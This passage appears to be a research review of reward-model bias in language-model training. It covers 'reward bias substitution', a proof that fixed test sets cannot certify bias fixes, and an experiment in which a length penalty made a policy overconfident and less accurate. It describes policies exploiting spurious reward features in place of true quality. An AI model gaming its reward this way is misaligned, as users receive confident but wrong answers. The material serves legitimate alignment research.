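Liu and colleagues trained reward models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3-Preference. On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger. Overall scores on RewardBench 2 rose by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger.

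The timing of the sensitivity measurement also mattered. Calculating sensitivity once, before training, lowered the smaller model's overall RM-Bench score from 69.0% to 66.4%, while recalculating it throughout training raised the score to 73.1%. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model's reliance on shortcuts emerges during training, so early measurements identify the wrong pairs. A new scoring layer also produces nearly arbitrary scores before training, so the first set of weights may have been mostly noise.

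### Trading one bias for another

When a reward model no longer favors length, the policy may exploit something else instead, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They classify the result of removing a bias by comparing the policies optimized before and after the change.

| Change in true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
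| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No real effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The right-hand column covers any change in the average of another spurious feature, even a decrease. A length correction that also made the policy less sycophantic would therefore count as contaminated, even though most people would welcome it. A separate category covers corrections whose result depends on the dataset developers used to estimate the bias.

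Substitution can happen through best-of-N sampling. Suppose a reward model adds up length, confidence and quality with equal weight, and the three are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will, on average, be about 1.02 standard deviations above the mean on each feature. If length is removed from the reward, that figure rises to about 1.25 for both confidence and quality, because equally strong selection now acts on two features instead of three.

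### Why a fixed test set can't certify a fix

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, even if the developers know the true reward of every response in it.

In the proof, the reward model adds up three quantities, which we can call length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. Only quality matters to people. The quantities are unrelated in the test set but may be correlated in the responses of the starting policy. With a normal distribution and a KL penalty coefficient β, the correction changes the policy's averages by

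change in confidence = −(covariance of length and confidence) / β

change in quality = −(covariance of length and quality) / β

where both covariances refer to the starting policy. The proof uses four starting policies, shown here with β = 1.

| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
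| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Just above 0 | −0.5 | Just below 0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in their starting policy. They all use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test-set scores are the same.

The weight on confidence also does not appear in the formulas, so confidence can change without the reward model favoring it. In this example, confidence changes because it is correlated with length in the policy's responses, whereas in the best-of-16 example it rises because selection on the other features becomes stronger. Lamparth and colleagues describe substitution as redirected optimization pressure, which fits the best-of-16 example better.

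The proof depends on the test responses coming from a different distribution than the starting policy's, as they usually do in benchmarks. If the test responses come from the starting policy, developers can reweight them to estimate what the optimized policy would do. This works poorly when optimization favors responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in scale. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on the policy as doubling the KL penalty. Subtracting a feature usually changes the scale, so a correction can weaken the policy's training without changing any rankings.

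### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues tested substitution by training a language model with 3 billion parameters on the scores of the Skywork Llama reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response and repeated the training four times at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
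| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence predicts correctness (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the harm.

The cause of the extra confidence is less certain. This reward model penalizes hedging, so the policy may have become more confident because doing so recovered some of the reward it lost on length. But phrases like "I'm not entirely sure" also add length, so any pressure to be brief would remove some of them. Training a policy on a length penalty alone would help separate these explanations.

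Lamparth and colleagues also chose the size of the penalty in advance instead of basing it on a measured bias, and Fein and colleagues had already found in tests that this reward model marks down padded correct answers. The experiment is good evidence that an improvement in length can hide damage elsewhere, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with a carefully estimated correction.

A second test used a published correction by Huang and colleagues, which estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across all the AlpacaEval responses, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 in five reward models. Among answers to the same request, however, the four newer models gave higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. Best-of-N selection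 compares only answers to the same request, and with one of the models, the accuracy of the selected math answers fell by 3.6 points.

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the reviewers' own retests. Twelve others reported that policies improved but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's true reward. The published results therefore can't rule out substitution, but this doesn't mean that the methods failed.

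They recommend that researchers who claim to have removed a bias should:

- use the corrected reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short training run, and measure the quality of the resulting responses
- report changes in other spurious features, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy
- report how the correction changes the scale of the scores
- repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families

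This test adds a list of features to the optimization test described at the start. Checking the list can show only that none of the listed features changed. Measuring true reward is also difficult on the open-ended tasks that need learned rewards, because it requires either new human judgments or a stand-in such as trivia accuracy.

By this standard, the fixes in this section have only partial support. Fein et al. and Ye et al. examined the responses their reward models selected or produced, but focused on quality and length. Moya et al. and the DynaCF researchers tested how well their models ranked given pairs, but not what an optimized policy would write.

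### Does any fix change the simplicity bias?

Every fix except the one by Yang and colleagues requires somebody to identify the unwanted feature, or at least a way to alter it.

| Fix | What developers must supply | What the fix changes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a direction | Examples with and without the feature | The scores of a finished model |
| Tie training | Equally good responses that differ in the feature | The training data |
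| PRISM | A measurement of each feature | The training objective |
| DynaCF | Rules for rewriting the surface of a response | The weight of each comparison |
| Length penalty | The cost of each extra token | The reward that the policy receives |

None of these methods makes correctness easier for the network to compute. Ties and reweighting make length a worse predictor, so a network that has learned length still makes errors that training can correct. This should reduce gradient starvation and make the network more likely to learn about correctness, but the same features remain easy to learn. PRISM does change the inductive bias by favoring functions that ignore the listed features, but the network can still learn the simplest of those functions. Lamparth and colleagues point to similar results in image classification, where suppressing one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

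Two experiments described earlier changed what was easy to learn. Tien and colleagues gave a robot's reward model an input that directly indicated a successful scratch, and Teney and colleagues tuned the activation functions of image classifiers. For a language reward model, the closest equivalent might be to start from a base model that represents correctness more clearly.

In the DynaCF results, retraining alone raised the smaller model's RM-Bench score by 8.2 points on safety and 5.7 on chat, but only 1.9 on math and 0.8 on code. If surface features had been the main obstacle to learning what makes a solution correct, we would expect larger gains on math and code. The results better fit a model that could already recognize safe and relevant answers but gave them too little weight, and that still can't check most of the algebra.
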